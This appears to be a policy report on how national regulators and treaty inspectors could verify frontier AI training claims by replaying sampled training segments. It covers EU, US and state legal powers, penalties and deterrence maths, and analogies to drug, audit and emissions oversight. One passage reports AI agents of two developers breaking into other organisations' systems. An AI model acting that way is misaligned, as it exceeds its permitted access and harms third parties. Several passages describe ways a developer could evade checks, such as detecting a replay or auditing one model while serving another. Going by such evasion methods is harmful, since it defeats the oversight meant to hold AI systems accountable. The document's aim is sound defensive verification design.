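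If the information it gathers isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* lets the European Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface through which other programs use the model.) *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies that the Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission's access can match or exceed what the developer gives its own employees. Neither text mentions training data or checkpoints from earlier in training.

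The power arguably covers them anyway, because the list in the regulation is open-ended, some employees can open the data and the checkpoints, and developers must provide all the elements of the model that the evaluation needs. But both texts grant access to a model, and the infrastructure they mention is for hosting a model, not training one. The Act's drafters also asked for data explicitly when they wanted it. Article 74, which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, gives authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets. A developer's lawyers would point out that Article 92 has no such wording.

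The Commission uses Article 92 for the code and the final weights, but Article 91, which covers "any additional information", is probably its better route to the data and the old checkpoints. No court has yet decided how far either power goes. Under Article 91, the Commission must show that it needs the material to assess compliance with the Act. This is easy to show for training compute, which determines which duties apply, and for a copyright filter, but harder for a claim about safety training that the developer made only in its marketing.

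The July regulation partly covers the other items on the list. The Commission can set technical requirements for its access, including minimum speed, which it might use to obtain time on the developer's own chips. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of that access, so the developer might not learn which segments the regulator drew. Outside experts must disclose their interests, keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols. The Commission must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't specify who pays for the computing, an omission that would matter for a replay, though it is unimportant when an evaluator sends prompts to a model.

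The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information and refusing access, so a developer can't count on a smaller fine by refusing access. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. In urgent cases, it can block a model before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and the initial evidence appears to show a breach.

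The time limits for fines suggest how long a developer should keep a transcript. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a later EU draft that lists six such steps, with the same ten-year limit. A developer that deletes its checkpoints after a year could therefore be fined for a false statement long after the best evidence has gone, even if it told the truth and can no longer prove it.

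### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that these covered protection against theft of the model, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor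 use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that in October the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, which would exclude these incidents. That argument would probably not stop a replay of a released model's training, since the Act's documentation duties cover how the developer trained it, but it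 could protect a run whose model the company never releases.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their security practices. It also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as compute use.

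So far, the AI Office has asked questions and read documents. There is no public record of it, or any other regulator, replaying part of a frontier model's training. The Office may not have the staff to start soon. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose fields include compute measurement, according to the European Commission.

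### California and New York

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, prohibits certain false statements, but it gives the state no specific right to a developer's data, code or checkpoints. The Attorney General could use California departments' general power to issue subpoenas during an investigation. A subpoena can cover existing files, but the developer could challenge it in court as too broad.

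California's SB 53 sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger. It set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, and it required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. This would have allowed checking by repetition for safety tests, though not for training. SB 53, the model for New York's later amendments, has no such requirement.

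Penalties of this size are too small to deter a large developer unless the chance of detection is very high. By the earlier calculation for a covert adversary, a penalty L deters gains of up to L × P / (1 − P), where P is the chance of detection. If 5% of the record is false and the regulator replays 59 segments, P is about 95%:

| | $1 million penalty | €600 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of segments false (P = 95%) | deters gains up to $19 million | deters gains up to €11.4 billion |
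| One false segment in 10,000 (P = 0.59%) | deters gains up to $5,900 | deters gains up to €3.6 million |

A state could multiply its penalty by counting each false statement as a separate violation. Damage to the company's reputation would add to the penalty. Even so, $19 million is only a little more than the $17 million cost of the example 10^25 FLOP training run, and a false claim about a leading model could be worth much more.

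### The federal government

The US federal government has more leverage over developers than the states do, but no standing right to inspect training records. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever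 covered anything beyond finished models.

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents when it investigates a deceptive claim, and anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation risks up to 20 years in prison. These laws are useful once an investigator has a reason to look, but they don't support routine checks of developers that nobody suspects.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes much closer to what replay needs. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. On request, developers would have to hand over the code, the training data, the weights and detailed information about training. They could not deploy a system without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million per day. The bill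 has not become law. It would settle the question of access that the EU's rules leave open, but it does not clearly require developers to save checkpoints during training, so a developer could comply fully and still lack the checkpoints needed for replay.

In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

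| Rule | Must the developer keep a transcript? | Access to data, code and checkpoints | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, only documentation | Code and final weights; the rest is arguable | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | No | General subpoena only | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No specific right | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
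| June 2026 US framework | None known | Models before release, by agreement | None for declining |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Not clearly | Code, data and weights | At least $1 million per day |

### Access by consent

Developers sometimes give outsiders access when no law requires it. Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

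An outside body with internal data was therefore able to correct a company's published account of something the company had every reason to know well. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, which is tolerable because confidential evidence is normal in auditing. The bigger weakness is that Anthropic took part voluntarily and could decline next time, as a developer with something to hide presumably would. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

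METR was studying the pace of research rather than how one model was trained, so it did not need to replay any training. Its work does suggest that expertise and confidentiality can be arranged when a company cooperates. A law is needed for companies that don't cooperate, and three older systems in the United States show how one could work.

### Drug reviewers re-run the analysis

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each patient's results from its clinical trials. In its *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide*, the FDA also asks for the programs that produced the main tables and figures on whether the drug works. FDA statisticians use these files to recompute the company's main results. They also try other reasonable methods, such as a different way of accounting for patients who dropped out, to see whether the conclusion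 holds.

The FDA examines the key trials in every application, so it does not sample at this stage. But recomputing a result only confirms that it follows from the submitted data. If a clinic invented patients, the recomputed result would still match. The FDA therefore sends inspectors to some of the trial sites to compare the submitted data with the original medical records. It chooses sites mainly by risk, looking for example at how many patients a site enrolled and whether its results differ from those of other sites.

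Replay would need the same division of work. The drug system also solves the record problem by making the company prove its case, so missing data hurts its application. If the FDA finds that a company made untrue statements of material fact, it can suspend its review of the company's other applications until an audit has shown which data is reliable.

The applicant pays for the review through a fee, which was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 for an application with clinical data. That is many times the roughly $100,000 of computing needed to replay 59 segments of the example run. Not every regulator has chosen to re-analyze companies' data, however. The European Medicines Agency traditionally relied on companies' own analyses and began a pilot project with patient-level data only in 2022.

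### Auditors repeat a sample of a company's checks

A company's accounts depend on controls, which are routine checks such as comparing each invoice with a delivery note before paying it. Auditors of companies listed in the United States have to test whether the important controls work. In the auditing standard AS 2201, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they normally provide. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares the result.

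In the Korean competition described earlier, experts inspected documents. Replaying training segments would instead be what auditors call re-performance, which means repeating the work being checked, and it would use the same sampling methods as an audit. Under the standard tables of the American accountants' institute, an auditor who expects no failures tests 59 items to be 95% confident that a control fails in fewer than 5% of cases. A regulator would likewise have to replay 59 segments to have a 95% chance of detecting a record that is 5% false. Auditors have used such samples for decades, so a court would not find the method strange.

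The weak point of the system is that companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It also created the oversight board, which is funded mainly by fees on listed companies. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years.

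Some audits are still poor despite inspection. The board's staff found that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The staff choose many audits for review because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is lower. The figures are still high enough to suggest that a regulator that leaves replay to private auditors should repeat some of the replays itself.

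### Emissions tests and Volkswagen

A manufacturer must obtain a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a new car in the United States. The manufacturer tests prototypes on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed driving pattern, and reports the results. The EPA can then call in any test vehicle and repeat the test at its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It confirms about 15–20% of results this way, according to the government's fuel economy website. The agency picks some vehicles at random and others because it has doubts about them. Manufacturers pay fees towards the programme with each application.

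Volkswagen passed these tests for years with diesel cars that broke the rules on the road. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, software in the cars recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory tests would not have revealed this, because the cars would have passed each time.

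The first evidence came from a different kind of measurement, made in 2013 when researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on public roads with portable equipment. The two Volkswagens' emissions were about 5 to 35 times the limit, while the BMW's generally stayed within it. After the researchers published these results in May 2014, California's regulator and the EPA spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for explanations. The company admitted the truth only after the regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. It later pleaded guilty and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

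Replay is less vulnerable to this trick than an emissions test, because it repeats a computation whose result the developer has already committed to. A model's behaviour during a replay can't change what happened in training. But if the replay runs on the developer's cluster, the developer's software could in principle detect it, so the regulator should supply the software and compute the hashes itself. The Volkswagen case also involved a mismatch between what was tested and what was sold, and a developer could do the equivalent by having one model audited and serving another. The regulator therefore needs some checks that don't start from the developer's transcript, such as cloud bills, prompts sent through ordinary accounts and reports from employees.

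### An arrangement that could work

In all three precedents, a firm has to produce records in a set form before anyone suspects it of wrongdoing. A rule for AI could start with the same requirement. Developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold would file hashes of their data, code and settings before training, and hashes of the checkpoints afterwards. They would keep the transcript for five years, to match the EU's basic period for fines, and longer if an investigation is open or a later model builds on the same weights.

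The rule should also set how often developers save a checkpoint, since storage is the largest expense. At the prices assumed earlier, keeping 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 300 billion weights for five years would cost $3.6 million, about a fifth of what it cost to train the model. Keeping 10,000 would cost $36 million, about twice the training cost. The sensible default is 1,000, with an exception for developers whose training is repeatable, so that they can recompute deleted checkpoints.

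The regulator would then replay some segments at random. Suppose 30 runs a year fall under the rule, each with 10,000 segments, and the regulator can afford to replay about 360 segments in total. It could copy the EPA and pick a fifth of the runs, replaying 60 segments from each of the six. A developer with a 5% false record would then face a 20% chance of selection and a 95% chance of detection if selected, or 19% overall. If the regulator instead replayed 12 segments from every run, the chance would be

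1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

Spreading the same work over all the runs more than doubles the chance of detection, because each extra segment from one run adds less than the one before. It also reduces the penalty needed for deterrence from about 4.3 times the developer's gain to about 1.2 times. Every audit requires reading the code and setting up the software, however many segments are replayed, so a regulator with a small staff may have to choose fewer runs. Computing costs are unlikely to be the obstacle, since replaying 59 segments from all 30 runs would cost about $3 million a year, less than the FDA charges for one application.

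Random replays rarely find a small falsehood, so the regulator also needs for-cause replays, aimed at particular segments. An employee's report, a jump between two checkpoints, or a mismatch between the training log and the cloud provider's bill could trigger one. The AI Office already has a tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. In these cases the regulator should be able to replay a whole stage of training if it has to, and to stop records from being deleted as soon as it gives notice.

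Few regulators could do all this with their own staff. Accredited auditors could run the replays, as long as the developer doesn't choose them. Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Regulators could reduce that dependence by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on developers. The regulator would also repeat a few of each auditor's replays.

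The same paper suggests showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This suits replay well, because the data and checkpoints would stay in the developer's building and the auditor would take away only the list of segments, the measured errors and a verdict.

If a segment also fails a second replay, the developer would have time to explain. The EU already gives companies at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, which seems enough to find a missing file or a wrong software version. Refusing a replay, or failing to keep the transcript, should carry a penalty at least as large as the one for the false claim a replay might have exposed.

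The EU could probably introduce part of this without a new act. The AI Act lets the Commission update Annex XI, the list of required documentation, as technology develops, so the Commission could add the hashes and the settings needed to repeat a run. Whether "documentation" covers petabytes of checkpoints is much less certain, so the EU's legislature may have to amend the act to create a full duty to keep them. California's lawmakers could extend the five-year retention rule in SB 53 from redacted text to training records. Congress would have to pass a bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's and add a duty to keep checkpoints.

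## What a national regulator can take on trust that a treaty inspector cannot

Shavit distinguishes domestic from international oversight of training records. In domestic oversight, a government checks companies inside its own borders, and can require them to keep records and punish them under civil or criminal law. In international oversight, states or an international body check companies and governments in other countries, which have to consent. Shavit's precedent for international oversight is the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

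Shavit assumes a covert adversary in both settings, but a company and a state have very different means of cheating. Scher and Thiergart plan for states that might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. Ansari expects companies to attack mostly through software, such as by modifying a chip's built-in programs, while a state could also take chips apart in specialised laboratories or tamper with them before delivery.

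Most research has focused on the international case, which is harder. Scher and Thiergart list domestic regulation with weaker adversaries as a subject for future work, so the national column below is partly an inference from the powers regulators normally have.

| Question | Treaty safeguard | National substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the data and weights? | A jointly trusted cluster that releases only a verdict | Confidentiality duties |
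| Whose hardware runs the replay? | A computer from each side, with matching results | Rented chips or the developer's cluster |
| Can the inspector believe the chips' logs? | Chip inspections, network taps and physical monitoring | Business records and subpoenas |
| Could there be a hidden data centre? | Satellites, intelligence and chip tracking | Sales, power and property records |
| Might the state help the developer cheat? | Inspections that cover all of a country's firms | Courts and protected whistleblowers |
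| What follows detection? | Referral to other states | More replays, questioning and fines |

### Secrets, and the machines that run the replay

A treaty inspector may work for a rival that would like to copy the model. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the worst case, in which the inspecting government and its companies work together to steal weights, code and training data. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues add that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty might also have to cover.

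In Shavit's design, the developer hands over only hashes at first. For the check, the developer loads the real files into a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The replay runs there, and the inspector learns only whether it succeeded.

A national regulator can let its own staff open the files, with penalties for anyone who leaks them. This is a big advantage because much of the work around a replay is reading. Someone has to check that the initialisation code doesn't load another model's weights, look through the safety examples, and judge the documents a filter let through. Under a treaty, both sides would have to approve a program for each of these tasks, and an inspector who noticed something odd would need another approved program to follow it up.

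The jointly trusted cluster is also hard to build. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order", and Cankaya explains that nobody has an accepted method of proving that a chip contains no hidden weakness. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own computer. Both machines receive the same files and repeat the work, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs match.

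This arrangement makes reproducibility more expensive. Each side would want processors made at home, so the two machines would probably contain different chips, and ordinary rounding would make their results differ. The states would have to accept differences within a set tolerance or require training that produces bit-identical results on any chip. A national regulator can use the same type of chip as the developer, so it needs only deterministic software, which adds far less to the cost of training.

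A regulator can normally trust rented chips because a developer is unlikely to have corrupted the chipmaker. Google is an exception because it trains its models on TPUs, chips it designs itself. A regulator that replayed a Google run on TPUs would be relying on hardware from the company under audit. To check that the TPUs compute what Google says they do, the regulator could repeat a few steps on another maker's chips and see whether the results match within a tolerance.

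### Chip logs and network taps

A state with unlimited access to its own chips could probably defeat the logging software that Shavit proposes for finding undeclared training. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering, either in the data centre or at a neutral site, and compare serial numbers to confirm that the owner still had the right chips. Shavit acknowledges that the chipmaker might also help a powerful state by building a back door into the logging software.

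Cankaya's design uses a network tap, a simple device on the cable between a group of servers and the outside world, to avoid relying on the chips' own reports. The tap copies all the traffic but sends the inspector only hashes of it, while the developer keeps the traffic. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching traffic. Both sides' computers then re-run the work that supposedly generated it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar gateway device, which would supply the raw evidence for such checks.

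A tap would miss data sent over a second, secret cable. Cankaya therefore adds physical monitoring, with guards or cameras to record who enters the data centre and which machines they touch, and sensors to detect radio or sound signals that could carry data out. The target cost is less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For a cluster worth $1 billion, those limits are $100 million and $10 million.

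A national regulator can start with cloud bills, electricity bills and purchase orders. These involve different businesses, so a developer that falsifies its own log has to make it match all of them, and the regulator can subpoena the other businesses' copies. The records are less detailed than a tap's, because a bill can show that 5,000 chips ran for a month but not what they computed. They are still enough for the regulator to identify which of the developer's log entries need a replay.

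### Hidden data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that many chips could cross the EU's compute threshold in a month and California's in less than a year.

Ownership records cover more chips than searches for buildings do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI identified the facilities for just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

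Within one country, a company would find it much harder to hide 10,000 chips. It would need a seller, a building and a large electricity supply, and the authorities could demand records of all three. The regulator's advantage shrinks with the size of the site, because smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

A company with something to hide would probably do better to rent chips abroad. Avellar and Grunewald describe export checks that could help a national regulator with this. The checks test whether exported chips are still in the authorised place, whether the organisation using them is legitimate, and whether it is using them for a prohibited purpose. The US Commerce Department, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald consider only methods that could be in use within about a year.

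### A state that helps its developer cheat

The most important difference between the two settings is whether the state can be trusted to enforce the rules. Cankaya assumes that under a treaty, a government and all its companies may be working together to break them. Shavit gives an example in which a government makes several firms each contribute a few chips to one secret run, so that inspecting any single firm would probably find nothing. An international body could respond by treating all the world's chips as one stock. Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, which is work for about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

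*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six independent checks, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to hide a violation. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The technical checks still need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state, while whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. How well those programmes and interviews work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

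A national regulator's greatest advantage over a treaty inspector is in detecting secret training. An engineer who reports an employer to the national regulator can have legal protection and may even receive a reward, while one who reports a secret state project to foreign inspectors may be committing a serious crime at home. A company also can't stop its cloud provider from answering a subpoena. Training a large model in secret would require many people to stay silent, and few companies can count on that.

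### What follows a failed replay

A replay that doesn't match could result from a false record, a hardware fault or an error in the checking software, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and warns that the check deters nobody if a state can explain away any mismatch as a malfunction, but that the treaty soon collapses if the other side treats every malfunction as a breach. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on a series of further disclosures that ends in a clear finding of error or malice.

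A national regulator faces the same uncertainty but has more ways to resolve it. It can repeat the replay on different machines, demand the neighbouring checkpoints and question engineers under oath. Refusing to cooperate is suspicious in both settings. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses. A national regulator can also fine the company for refusing.

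An international inspectorate that finds a violation usually has to rely on others to penalize it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, reports apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. A national regulator can impose a penalty itself if the law allows it, but that helps only if the penalty is large enough to deter violations.

### How likely does detection have to be?

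The earlier deterrence calculation can also give the detection probability, P, above which cheating stops paying. For a gain G and a penalty F, the condition is:

P × F > (1 − P) × G, which means P > G / (G + F)

If the gain is $50 million and the fine is $1 million, P has to be above 50/51, or 98%. With a fine of $600 million, P only has to be above 50/650, or about 8%. The two fines are roughly the maximums under California's SB 53 and, for a large company, the EU's AI Act.

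The size of the fine therefore determines how much of the run the regulator has to replay. The table uses the earlier example of a 10^25 FLOP run with 10,000 segments, each costing about $1,700 to replay, and assumes that replay exposes every false segment drawn.

| False segments | Replays needed with a $1 million fine | Replays needed with a $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 77 ($134,000) | 2 ($3,500) |
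| 10 | about 3,250 ($5.6 million) | 80 ($139,000) |
| 1 | 9,804 ($17 million) | 770 ($1.3 million) |

With the small fine, a regulator would have to replay almost the whole run to deter a falsehood in a single segment. Its power to read files and subpoena records would still help it choose where to look, but random checks alone would deter very little.

The formula also assumes that a developer loses the gain when the falsehood comes to light, which can make deterrence look easier than it is. A company that has already won customers or investors with a false claim may keep much of the benefit. If it keeps the full gain, P × F has to exceed G, and a $1 million fine can't deter a false claim worth $50 million even if detection is certain. The $600 million fine is still enough if the probability of detection is above about 8.3%.

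Besides the fine, lost customers, private lawsuits or an order to withdraw the model could easily cost a company $50 million, which would bring the required probability down to about 50%. A state that violates a treaty pays no fine but may lose the other side's restraint, which could be worth far more to it. A national regulator with weak penalties can therefore lose most of the advantage that its legal powers give it over a treaty inspector, because it can collect evidence much more cheaply but needs much more of it.

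### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for what an audit of an AI company can establish. Its four AI Assurance Levels differ in how much evidence the auditor sees and how much they must assume. The costs and dates are rough estimates from that time.

| Level | Evidence | What the auditor still assumes | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks of testing through an interface, with some internal information | The company's statements are mostly true | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
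| 2, moderate | Months of access to documents, staff and samples of logs; repeats some of the company's own tests | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years of full access, continuous monitoring and an account of all computing, including "proof of training" | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
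| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Nobody has compromised the chip supply chain or found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the 2027 dates depend on large investments beginning soon. They call level 4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that it might eventually be necessary for verifying cooperation between the United States and China.

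A national replay fits best at level 2, with one piece of evidence from level 3. The regulator doesn't have to trust the developer about the segments it replays, which goes beyond level 2. But the levels describe confidence in a whole company, and a replay covers only one declared run. An auditor at level 3 should be able to say that the company has no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. A regulator can't say that after a replay unless it has also accounted for the company's chips. Continuous monitoring would be a further step.

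The doubts about level 3 therefore don't rule out a sampled replay now. A regulator with a suitable law could compel the access that a private auditor has to negotiate, which would remove much of the organisational difficulty, but replaying training at frontier scale would still be technically difficult. A regulator should avoid describing a successful replay as "high assurance", because customers might take that as a judgement on the whole company.

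Ansari is more doubtful about using this kind of evidence in domestic regulation. The study rates proof of training as a strong fit for treaties but applicable domestically only "with caveats", and says that it still needs research. Ansari finds that national regulators can manage with cloud records, identity checks on cloud customers and software that recognises training. That argument is good for checking whether a company crossed a compute threshold, but much weaker for the other three claims, because a cloud bill doesn't show a model's starting weights, its safety training or what its developer left out of the data.

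### Where national trust fails

A national regulator's advantages depend on having authority over the developer and being independent of it. Neither condition always holds.

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the European Commission deals mainly with foreign companies. It can fine them or keep their models off the European market, but it can't send officers to search a building in California. The developer's own government may also object. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, which might include the files the Commission needs. An American regulator could run the replay and share the result, but the Commission would then have to trust that regulator. Ansari describes one possible model, the Financial Action Task Force, whose member countries agree on common rules against money laundering and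 review how well the others apply them.

With state-backed laboratories, a national regulator faces much of the same problem as a treaty inspector. If a ministry of defence pays for a model, it may classify the training records, and an employee who reveals them may face prosecution. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission couldn't demand a replay of a purely military model's training. A national body could still check such a model if its staff had security clearance and didn't answer to the ministry that paid for it, but outsiders would have to trust the body's result.

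Regulators may also want the company to succeed. South Korea's science ministry both supports the teams in its AI competition and judges their models' origins, so a finding of copying would embarrass the programme as well as the team. The exclusion of Naver Cloud suggests that this interest doesn't always prevent an adverse finding, but the company had disclosed the borrowed components itself. A simple safeguard would be to file the hashes of each transcript with a second body, such as the national audit office, which could order its own replay later.

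Finally, a company may have good reason to distrust its own government. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation two to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August another federal court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

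A training transcript records in detail how a company shapes its model's behaviour, which was close to the centre of that dispute. A company in Anthropic's position could reasonably fear that files it gave to a civilian regulator would reach the Pentagon. Confidentiality duties protect it poorly if the government that enforces them is also its opponent. The law could forbid the regulator from sharing the files with other agencies and let the company challenge any exception in court before it took effect. A replay on the developer's premises, as suggested earlier, would be a more reliable safeguard if the machine had no outside connection and the regulator took away only the verdict. This simpler version of the treaty cluster would give the regulator less freedom to read the files, though its staff could still read samples on the premises.

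### Would national replay prepare the way for a treaty?

Several researchers expect national checks to help with international ones. Scher and Thiergart say that many methods serve both purposes, so early work could be crucial even if only domestic rules prove necessary. Shavit suggests that companies start now by publishing hashes of their transcripts, helping other companies verify them, and practising chip inspections with governments. Ansari proposes building national regulation first, then agreements between two states, then a wider treaty.

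National replay would produce some things that a treaty needs. Developers would settle on a format for transcripts and make their training software deterministic. Regulators would learn how often an honestly reported segment fails replay, and why. Cankaya regards that knowledge as essential, because without a record of common false alarms neither side can tell a malfunction from a breach. Collecting that record in audits of companies is much safer than collecting it in the first months of a treaty between rivals.

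The opposite argument is that national replay works because the regulator can compel answers, use ordinary chips and count on the courts, advantages that a treaty lacks. Shavit's framework for treaties depends on the consent of the inspected state, which can withdraw it. Testing a method only on companies with a legal duty to cooperate doesn't show that it would work against a state with billions of dollars to spend on deceiving inspectors. Ansari's historical comparison doesn't settle the matter either. Nuclear control began with agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union and grew into a wider treaty, so it doesn't show how domestic regulation can grow into an agreement between rivals.

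Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared models came from the declared training, that these models meet the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. Replay serves the first task, and experience with it would be useful under any treaty. A national regulator handles the last two largely with subpoenas and business records, so its experience there would be little help to an inspector who has neither. Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort, which would include building special hardware and a mutually verified data centre. National replay would not by itself produce the hardware or the data centre.

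The case for national replay therefore has to rest on its domestic benefits, but some design choices could make it more useful internationally at little extra cost. Regulators could run at least some audits on the developer's premises and release only a verdict. This would give them practice with the arrangement a treaty would need, and companies that distrust their government would have less reason to resist. If regulators instead copied every transcript to their own servers, they would get used to a method that no rival state could accept.
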